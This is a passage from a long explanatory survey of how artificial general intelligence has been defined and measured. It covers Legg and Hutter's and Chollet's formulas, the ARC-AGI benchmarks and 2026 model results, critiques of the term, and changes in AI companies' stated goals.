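In the invented example below, E contains only three environments, and the programs are unrealistically short. The specialist is a chess program that presses buttons almost at random.

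| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of several buttons always pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The paying button changes in a regular pattern | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| A chess endgame | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.106** | **0.322** |

The generalist scores three times as high, although it is much worse at chess. Speed of learning also affects the score, even though the formula has no separate term for it, because V adds up reward from the first turn. An agent that takes a long time to find the right button misses the reward it could have earned in that time.

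Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To show that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a researcher must rule out every shorter program. Some of these run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness avoided this problem by testing agents on programs sampled at random from a very simple programming language. Their estimates ranked several simple learning agents in roughly the order experts would expect. They used whichever programs they drew instead of the shortest ones, so they measured only something close to Υ.

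The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, because the length of a program depends on the language. Suppose a different machine has chess built in, so that the endgame takes 2 bits and the constant button takes 5. The specialist now scores 0.281 and the generalist 0.191, though neither agent has changed. By a standard theorem, switching machines changes K by at most a constant c, the length of a program that translates between the two. But a change of c bits can multiply a weight by 2ᶜ, which is about 10³⁰ for a translator of only 100 bits. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and another gives it a score close to the minimum. Someone therefore has to decide which environments are natural before the formula can rank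 agents, although the formula seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

Universal intelligence also does not depend on how an agent acquired its behaviour. If a designer hand-coded the right responses to the simplest environments, the agent would score as well on them as one that had worked out the responses itself. Nobody could do this for infinitely many environments, but the simplest ones have most of the weight in the overall score.

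### Chollet's definition

Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated range of tasks, relative to a system's prior knowledge, its experience, and how difficult the tasks are to generalize to. This definition adjusts for skill that comes from built-in knowledge or extensive training.

1. **Priors** are what the system knew about the task before it started, whether from its designer or, in a person's case, from evolution.

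2. **Experience** is the relevant information the system takes in while learning the task.

3. **Generalization difficulty** is how much of a full solution goes beyond anything the training examples show. It is low if the test closely resembles the practice.

Chollet expresses all three as quantities of information, using Kolmogorov complexity. This means that nobody can calculate his measure exactly either. Leaving out the averages over tasks and over different courses of training, the core of it is

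skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems both reach full skill, 1.0, at a game with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.1 units of experience and scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1), or 2.0. The second needs 0.8 and scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.6. A skill test would rate them equal. These numbers are also invented, and are meaningful only relative to each other.

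Legg and Hutter aimed for a universal measure. Chollet thought that people are general only within the range of problems that matter to them, and that a useful test should compare machines with people on that range. For the comparison to be fair, the test should draw only on priors that both have. He chose what psychologists call core knowledge, which appears in early childhood: objects persist, some things act with goals, and small numbers and simple shapes have regular properties.

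### Coloured grids: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the definition. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as "keep only the largest shape", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice on one should not help much with the next.

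People vary widely in how well they solve these puzzles. In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris and colleagues tested about 1,700 people and found that the average participant solved 64% of the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set. Almost every puzzle was solved by at least one person. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o solved only about 5% in 2024, although it was trained with far more data and computation. Chollet took this as evidence that larger models were gaining skill without gaining much intelligence.

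Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, ended that period. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the contest's spending limit and 88% with 172 times as much computation. The larger run cost thousands of dollars a puzzle. OpenAI had also trained the model on some of the public practice puzzles. A year later GPT-5.2 passed 90% at about $12 a puzzle.

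The test was also flawed because some of its puzzles could be solved by brute force, and solving a puzzle that way is little evidence of an ability to learn. In a 2020 contest, the best entry solved 21% of the hidden puzzles, but the entries together solved about half, and most entries worked by trying huge numbers of candidate rules.

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet set up with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the format, but its puzzles combined several rules or made a rule depend on context, so that blind search would have too many possibilities to try. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The average participant solved about 60% of the puzzles, while the best models scored under 5%.

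*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and that the winner scored 24%. The winners trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles, so they gained skill through large amounts of training data, as Chollet had described. Commercial models scored higher by then. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54%. Poetiq's system used a refinement loop, in which a program repeatedly proposes an answer, gets feedback on it and revises it.

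Chollet and colleagues suspected that models reasoned well mainly on subjects their training data covered. ARC Prize had noticed that one version of Gemini 3 used the test's standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, though nobody had told it what that was. The model had evidently seen this type of puzzle before, even though the specific puzzles were new to it.

By November 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 95.8%, and smaller teams were close behind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in that year's contest passed 85% on the private puzzles, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the contest's public leaderboard, just under what Claude Opus 4.5 had scored a year before. That model is thousands of times too small to be a useful general assistant, so a very narrow system can score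 well on these puzzles.

| Test | Released | Early model scores | First score above 90% | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% | December 2025 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | July 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | September 2026 | 100% |

### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

The puzzles in the first two tests present all the relevant information at once, but outside a test people usually have to find it themselves. ARC-AGI-3 therefore consists of 135 small turn-based games with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels build on earlier ones. After random button-pressing beat a few of the games in a 2025 trial, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*,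 the designers set out to make the final set more resistant to it.

The score depends on whether a player finishes a level and how many actions it takes. According to The Decoder, the scoring squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions. If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 gets 25%, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. An agent can therefore complete some levels and still score under 1%.

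ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study used for the human side of the comparison, which tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person saw a game once and had a single attempt at it. ARC Prize calls the test "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people, out of a panel of about ten, beat each game. It dropped or revised any game that proved too hard. The claim doesn't mean that a typical player could beat every game. In the 25 public games, participants finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game beat it, and two out of fourteen beat one of the hardest.

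ARC Prize at first used the second-best player as the baseline for each level. It found that this rewarded lucky guesses, so in April 2026 it changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that excellent play on the other levels of a game can make up for one poor level.

No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and beat five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

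OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", both on games that ARC Prize has not published. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter uses OpenAI's own method of managing long conversations, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the older part of a conversation when it gets too long.

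Astra scored 98.6% in an adapter run at maximum reasoning effort. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead it saw something closer to an on-off pattern, in which a model that had learned how a game worked then played it in about as few actions as a person.

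Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which rules it had confirmed and which moves it planned next. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote small programs for particular games. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finder, then added rules for combat, then a model of the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

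Later models have done about as well. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's results list with those that Faisal reports.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The results list does not label the harness used for Claude's 97.7%, but it can't be the standard one, where Claude scored 81.2%. The models score almost the same with adapters, but Claude leads by more than 30 points on the standard harness.

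### A model or a system?

The dispute over what these scores measure began before Astra. In July, OpenAI staff looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of discarding it, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same scale.

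ARC Prize replied that it uses one setup for every company's models to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September it added the adapter scores but kept the standard ones, saying that the two measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. The adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it.

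The adapter seems fairer for comparing a machine with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. A person who had to rely on written notes after each turn would also do worse, and we would attribute that to the memory loss. The adapter also contains nothing specific to games, since OpenAI's ordinary products manage long conversations in the same way. The standard harness is still useful because it tests whether a model can judge what it will need to know later and write it down. Astra is much worse at that than at playing the games.

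Preserved reasoning may not be the main cause of the gap. ARC Prize also ran Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none", and its score still rose from 35.2% with the standard harness to 96.7% with the adapter. If that setting switches off private reasoning, there was little to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from how the adapter keeps the game's history.

Other harnesses supply more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what they had seen, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games. The same weights therefore scored 13%, 38% and 95% in three different harnesses. The 95% is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the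 better result, and because anyone can study the public games in advance. But these advantages are too small to explain most of the difference.

It is harder to decide how much credit for the 95% belongs to the model and how much to the developers of its harness. Chollet argued in a 2019 paper that a system shows real generality only on problems that neither it nor its developer has prepared for. The harness's developers had already decided that a player should form hypotheses and test them, as a physicist would. ARC-AGI-3 was meant in large part to test whether a model could come up with that approach itself. Astra did work out a similar approach on its own, so its score is better evidence of general ability than the same score from a model that had been told what to do.

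*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 contest. Its agents were built on a freely available Chinese model, compressed to run on limited hardware without internet access. They kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3, more than Astra with the standard harness. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together rather than to any single component.

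Burnell and colleagues' preference for testing whole systems therefore fits the evidence, provided that the harness is the one people will use and the tester publishes its details. Even a test of "the model" alone runs the model in some harness, however minimal.

### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it released its human data in April 2026, it wrote that AGI did not yet exist and cited the data as proof. Five months later, Astra had closed the gap with human performance, and ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The two statements are consistent because the definition requires a system to be able to learn simple games that people can learn, but a system that can do this may still lack other required abilities. ARC Prize had also said at launch that a top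 score would not prove that a system was AGI.

Its reason is that the games are limited. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite end. Real projects often lack all three features. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive and welcomes the symbolic models that Astra builds, having argued for years that AI needs them. But he writes that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and suspects that it will work best where answers can be checked. Each game is also short, so the test does not show whether a system could work for months without losing what it had learned.

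A further reason for doubt is that ARC-AGI-3 counts only a player's actions within a game, which are just part of the experience in the denominator of Chollet's formula. Before its first move, Astra had trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and its score is not reduced for that. The test uses unfamiliar games to try to make prior knowledge irrelevant, but earlier practice at working out rules may still help a great deal. "Efficiently" can also refer to money. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for at most 110 games, or at least $170 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each win. Computing costs tend to fall fast, though, so this is the weakest of the reasons.

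Chollet has suggested a different sign of AGI, which is that people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. No single test can establish that, but a series can, if each new version takes longer to design and less time to beat. The dates so far are consistent with newer versions taking less time to beat. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, will require a system to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones. Many people would find that hard too. If ordinary people can't do the new tasks easily, a machine's failure will no longer show that it learns less well than a person.

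## The case against using the term AGI

The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Many researchers respond by working on a better definition. Others would rather drop the term, for different reasons. Some think it is too vague to mean anything, while others think that even a precise definition would describe the wrong goal, or an event of little importance.

### One goal for a whole field

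In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to making AGI the guiding goal of all AI research. They decline to define AGI because its meaning is disputed. They describe six "traps" that exist throughout the field, which they believe talk of AGI makes worse.

1. Illusion of consensus: people share a word and assume that they share a goal.
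2. Supercharging bad science: a vague goal makes results hard to refute. One paper presented a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
3. Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present a choice about what matters as a technical fact. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of the examples.
4. Goal lottery: luck or money selects the goal. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while industry bet heavily on expert systems, an older approach.
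5. Generality debt: calling a system "general" lets its developers put off deciding what it is for. Machine-learning researchers use at least eight notions of generality, including variety of tasks, variety of data and success on tasks absent from training.
6. Normalized exclusion: the people affected, experts in other fields and researchers without vast computing power have little say in the goal.

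Some of these criticisms fit known cases well. Universal intelligence's ranking of agents depends on the choice of reference machine, so the measure is less neutral than it looks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubted whether benchmarks like ARC do more good than harm, because people are tempted to chase the top score on a famous test. The winners of the 2025 contest trained heavily on synthetic puzzles, which fits that worry.

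The claim that the term AGI makes the traps worse has less support. The examples come from a field where talk of AGI is everywhere, so there is nothing to compare them with. Benchmark chasing and unequal access to computers would probably continue even if everyone stopped using the term.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more people in setting them. They acknowledge that a better account of AGI might avoid the traps, and say that DeepMind's levels arguably avoid the first. But people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also expect the words "intelligence" and "general" to encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that the vagueness benefits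 investors and companies because it keeps their promises open-ended.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That is no more specific than AGI, and people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that researchers can check whether a particular product meets the needs of particular users, but that is a specific goal of the kind they had already recommended.

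### General at which tasks?

Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* makes a more radical claim: unless the speaker specifies the tasks and resources, "this system is AGI" is not false but undefined. Majumdar writes the full claim as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

A is the system, T the set of possible tasks, μ the mix (how often each task comes up), Π the scoring rule, and B the budget of computation, memory, time, practice and tools. The system has to meet nine requirements. The first is breadth:

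P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn from the mix μ

The system must score at least θ on all but a small share δ of the tasks. It must also learn new tasks with limited practice, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills, cope with small disturbances, pursue high-level goals, use tools well, judge its own chances of success and keep to constraints.

According to the first theorem, a system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof uses two imaginary worlds, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly. Breadth means little in a world with one task, but the conclusion also holds for realistic mixes. In the invented economy used earlier to test OpenAI's Charter, the AI system stopped qualifying as AGI when software developers became care workers, although the system had not changed.

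Majumdar then argues that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. This is true only of a system whose failure rate is already at the limit the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails on 2%. If tasks that it always fails replace a share η of the mix, its failure rate becomes 0.02(1 − η) + η, which exceeds 5% only when η is above about 3.1%. The theorem covers only changes larger than the allowed failure rate.

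A third result concerns transfer, meaning how far practice on some tasks helps with others:

|expected gap| ≤ √(2I/n)

The gap is the difference between a system's average score on n practice tasks and its average on new tasks from the same mix. I measures how much information the system has absorbed from the practice tasks. With 10,000 tasks and I = 50, the expected gap is at most 10 percentage points. Majumdar treats this bound as a limit on transfer and concludes that practice results can't certify broad transfer when I is small. The formula implies the opposite, because practice scores predict scores on new tasks better when I, and therefore the gap, is smaller.

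The theorem on robustness is wrong as stated. Under the theorem, a system fails the robustness requirement if a disturbance harms it on any share of tasks above zero, but the requirement allows a share δ of such failures. The proof relies on 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is true only if δ is zero.

Another theorem shows that a system's lowest average over all possible mixes equals its score on its worst task, since a mix can consist of that task alone. Majumdar concludes that no one can define AGI independently of the mix. But a system that reached the threshold on every task would pass with any mix. So forecasters who ask when machines will do "every task" better than people, as Grace and colleagues did, don't need to specify how often each task comes up, though they still have to say what counts as a task.

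The last main result uses Rice's theorem (1953), under which no program can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Majumdar infers that no procedure can reliably certify AGI, including one that an AI runs on itself, and that plans for AI to improve itself repeatedly are ill-posed if they depend on such a certificate. However, Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that works for all programs. It also rules out a universal checker for programs that sort lists, yet programmers prove particular sorting programs correct. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit, a tester can also run the system on all of them.

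It is still reasonable to demand that anyone who claims AGI name the tasks, the scoring and the budget. Definitions that come with a test already specify much of this.

### An essentially contested concept

The philosopher W. B. Gallie called terms such as "art" and "democracy" "essentially contested concepts". Competent speakers keep disagreeing about what these terms apply to because the terms express approval as well as describe. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds several of the same features in the term AGI and predicts that more evidence about what AI systems can do will not end the dispute. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) had already traced the disagreement over AGI to conflicting values, since deciding which forms of intelligence are worth building is partly political.

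Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. One condition is that the rival parties recognise a shared example. For AGI, the obvious example is a human being, but some researchers deny that human intelligence is general.

Some of the disagreement may also come from ambiguity. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results. Two people may agree on every fact about a model but disagree about whether it is AGI, because one requires it to think as people do and the other only requires it to do the work. Using a separate term for each meaning would settle that disagreement, but new terms wouldn't settle one about which abilities deserve the most weight.

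Aguilera Briones sets out a way to check whether a definition of AGI is fit to decide public questions, such as whether a law or a contract now applies, and rates one example of each type of definition on five criteria. The paper doesn't propose abolishing the term.

| Definition | Can be tested | Breadth fixed in advance | Clear about autonomy | Clear about the comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
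| Better than people at cognitive tasks (the popular version) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A separate, unscored audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the result, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. A financial interest matters if the definition is to serve as a public standard, just as it would if a company wrote its own safety rules, though it doesn't make the definition wrong. Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that adopt foreign definitions without the expertise to challenge them.

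The paper then tests the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim can pass under the popular definition, since whoever makes it also chooses the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they require a match in every domain, and the systems tested in 2025 failed. The claim also failed under Chollet's approach, although that result relies on an ARC score that is now out of date.

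Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same scores. Others might well score the definitions differently. The score of "partial" for the Charter's testability looks generous, because five readings of "most economically valuable work" produced both passes and failures in the invented economy. The scoring is also based on the assumption that the purpose is to reach a public verdict. For an early warning of danger, a definition that sometimes raises a false alarm could be better than a precise one that is met too late.

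### Would the arrival of AGI matter?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue, without relying on the term's vagueness, that if AGI were so momentous, it should be obvious when someone has built it. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, because nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and the result changed world politics at once. They expect AGI to have no such clear threshold and no immediate effect.

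Their economic argument is that technology takes time to spread. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and laws have to change. This took decades for electricity and computing. They also expect knowledge of how to build AI to cross borders quickly, so a country that reached AGI first would not keep its lead for long.

On safety, they distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what its surroundings let it do, such as ordering materials or directing experiments. People can withhold power from a very capable system, so no level of capability is by itself a point of no return.

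They also find a flaw in each main type of definition. Whether a system meets a definition based on effects depends as much on the world as on the system. For example, AI can't outperform a medical researcher if society rightly refuses to let it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to check, and those based on tests encourage developers to train for the tests.

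The essay goes too far in claiming that declaring AGI would have no consequences. For years, commercial rights in the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on such a declaration. A contract can give legal force to an arbitrary threshold, but this doesn't show that the technology changes at that threshold.

More importantly, AI may spread quickly in the places that matter most. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the ability exists. AI companies are lightly regulated, keen on new technology and already trying to automate their own research. If AI greatly sped up that research, large effects could begin there before hospitals and law firms had changed their procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because AI research has bottlenecks of its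 own, but they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems. They add that AGI definitions don't capture this danger, since AGI and rapid self-improvement could each exist without the other. So even if Cotra is right, the event to watch for is the automation of AI research, which can be named without using the term AGI.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, but how reassuring it is depends on what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives, with regulation where necessary, to keep AI under human oversight. If competition instead pushed companies to hand over control as soon as systems seemed competent, AI would gain power as it became more capable.

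### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, proposes a different target. It starts by denying that people are general. We seem general to ourselves because we don't notice the tasks that are beyond us. Magnus Carlsen is often called the greatest chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

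Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, because the first claim is about what is possible in principle and the second is about what happens in practice. Neither claim shows that "general" is the wrong word. A general practitioner doesn't treat every possible illness, and most definitions of AGI require only a range of abilities like a human's.

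They propose that a useful target must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and reject existing definitions of AGI for failing at least one of these criteria. They would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure SAI by how fast a system learns new tasks. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that devotes all its resources to folding proteins should do it better than one that also has to fold laundry.

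Dropping the word "general" makes the definition more consistent, but the other two criteria have problems. The definition sets no time limit for adapting, so a system that needed a thousand years to learn plumbing could qualify, even though Goldfeder and colleagues rejected Hassabis's assumption of unlimited time. They also fault OpenAI's Charter because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but "any task humans can do" has the same problem. Measuring speed on a sample of tasks would help, though someone would have to choose the sample, and earlier training on similar tasks would make a system look like a fast learner. Unlike Chollet's formula, SAI's measure doesn't correct for such training. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "utility" undefined, so SAI, like AGI, doesn't settle which tasks matter.

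*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) uses a similar name for a different idea. A system has artificial adaptive intelligence to the extent that it can perform competitively on diverse tasks without people setting its hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that the engineer chooses and the model doesn't learn, such as the number of layers or the size of the weight changes. A typical project involves more than fifty, and Kriuk also counts choices such as how to word a prompt.

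Kriuk calls the definition falsifiable and countable. The number of settings can be counted, at least roughly, although a developer could reduce it by permanently fixing a setting and hiding it from users. But "competitive" and "diverse" can't be counted, and they again raise the questions of how well a system must perform and at which tasks. The idea can't replace the term AGI in any case, because Kriuk places it between narrow AI and AGI, the stage in which systems form their own goals.

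### Can people do without the word?

A vague term can still be useful. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues against pursuing AGI through ever larger models and favours many specialised systems that work together, but it keeps AGI as a "useful reference point" for how broad their combined abilities should be. AI researchers have also worked on "agents" for more than 50 years without agreeing on what an agent is. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) accepts that this vagueness can help people explore different approaches, but argues that the harm now outweighs this benefit.

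Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compares AGI to a cloud in a 2026 essay. From far away, people can point at a cloud and agree on the direction. In the early 2000s, every AI system was so narrow that "AGI" pointed clearly enough towards something else. Today's systems are inside the cloud. They have passed some definitions of AGI and fall short of others, so the term no longer points in a clear direction. This seems right, and it means that the editors who chose the name and the critics who now want to drop it can both have had good reasons.

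Graded definitions such as DeepMind's levels address part of the criticism, because they replace one threshold with several and let people say how far a system has come. They don't address Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, because even a precise level doesn't show how quickly hospitals or factories will change.

Toner suggests that forecasters name the event they expect to change things, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as people. Cotra, who tries to avoid saying "AGI", proposes a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, with the robots, factories and power plants they need, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. In January 2026 she thought such a population would more likely than not exist within ten years. Her description is vivid enough to expose disagreement, because many people who say that AGI is already here would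 find her forecast absurd.

Her milestone also has limits. Nobody can run the test, and she expects a period when it will be unclear whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. The milestone suits her own concern, whether AI could take over the world, better than it suits planning for unemployment. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she calls it a late milestone and expects weaker versions, such as how many people a given AI population would still need, to be more useful for policy.

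Lawmakers have so far based their main thresholds on training compute rather than on AGI. Training compute is a crude measure of risk, but a company can calculate it without an agreed definition of general intelligence.

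## How AI companies have changed their definitions and goals

Lawmakers rarely use the term AGI, but AI companies have put it in mission statements and, in one case, a contract worth billions of dollars. Several have since redefined it or adopted another goal. The table lists the main changes.

| Company | Date | Definition or goal | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2018 | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Starting point |
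| OpenAI | February 2023 | "generally smarter than humans" | No mention of autonomy or paid work |
| OpenAI | July 2024 | Five levels, from chatbots to organizations | Stages instead of one threshold |
| OpenAI | February 2025 | Complex problems "at human level, in many fields" | Matching people is enough |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | AI research intern by September 2026, AI researcher by March 2028 | Dates, for one kind of work |
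| OpenAI | April 2026 | "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" | Same mission, no definition |
| Google DeepMind | November 2023 | Levels based on percentiles of skilled adults | Stages instead of one threshold |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" | One sentence for general readers |
| Google DeepMind | March 2026 | A profile of ten mental faculties | Comparison with a broad sample of adults |
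| Anthropic | October 2024 | "powerful AI" | Avoids the term AGI |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | A safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Company announces that it has met it |
| Meta | January 2024 | "full general intelligence" | Starting point |
| Meta | July 2025 | "personal superintelligence" | Defined by whom it serves |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | "humanist superintelligence" | Its own goal, separate from OpenAI's |
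| DeepSeek | December 2024 | "the ultimate goal of AGI" | No definition given |

### OpenAI from the Charter to the five levels

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most paid work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised in the Charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously, and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Estimating that chance requires a clear definition of AGI.

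In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that could answer any question but had to wait for instructions at every step might meet this definition but not the Charter's, which requires autonomy. Speaking to the Australian magazine Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant and what the systems would be smarter at. OpenAI kept the Charter on its website, where it remained in August 2026, so the company had two public definitions.

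In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) describe the levels as follows.

1. **Chatbots** can hold a conversation.
2. **Reasoners** can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. **Agents** can spend several days taking actions for a user.
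4. **Innovators** can help with inventions.
5. **Organizations** can do the work of a whole organization.

OpenAI executives told staff that the company was on level 1 and close to level 2. DeepMind's levels measure how well a system does across a range of tasks, whereas OpenAI's levels describe kinds of activity, which AI systems need not become capable of in this order. AlphaFold, for example, has helped biologists make discoveries but cannot hold a conversation. OpenAI's top level is also more than any one person could do, since it involves the work of a whole organization.

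None of the five descriptions marks the point where AGI begins. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated this as an advantage. In a January 2025 interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said that some people would call each level AGI. He hoped the scale would show how far the technology had come without requiring a yes-or-no answer.

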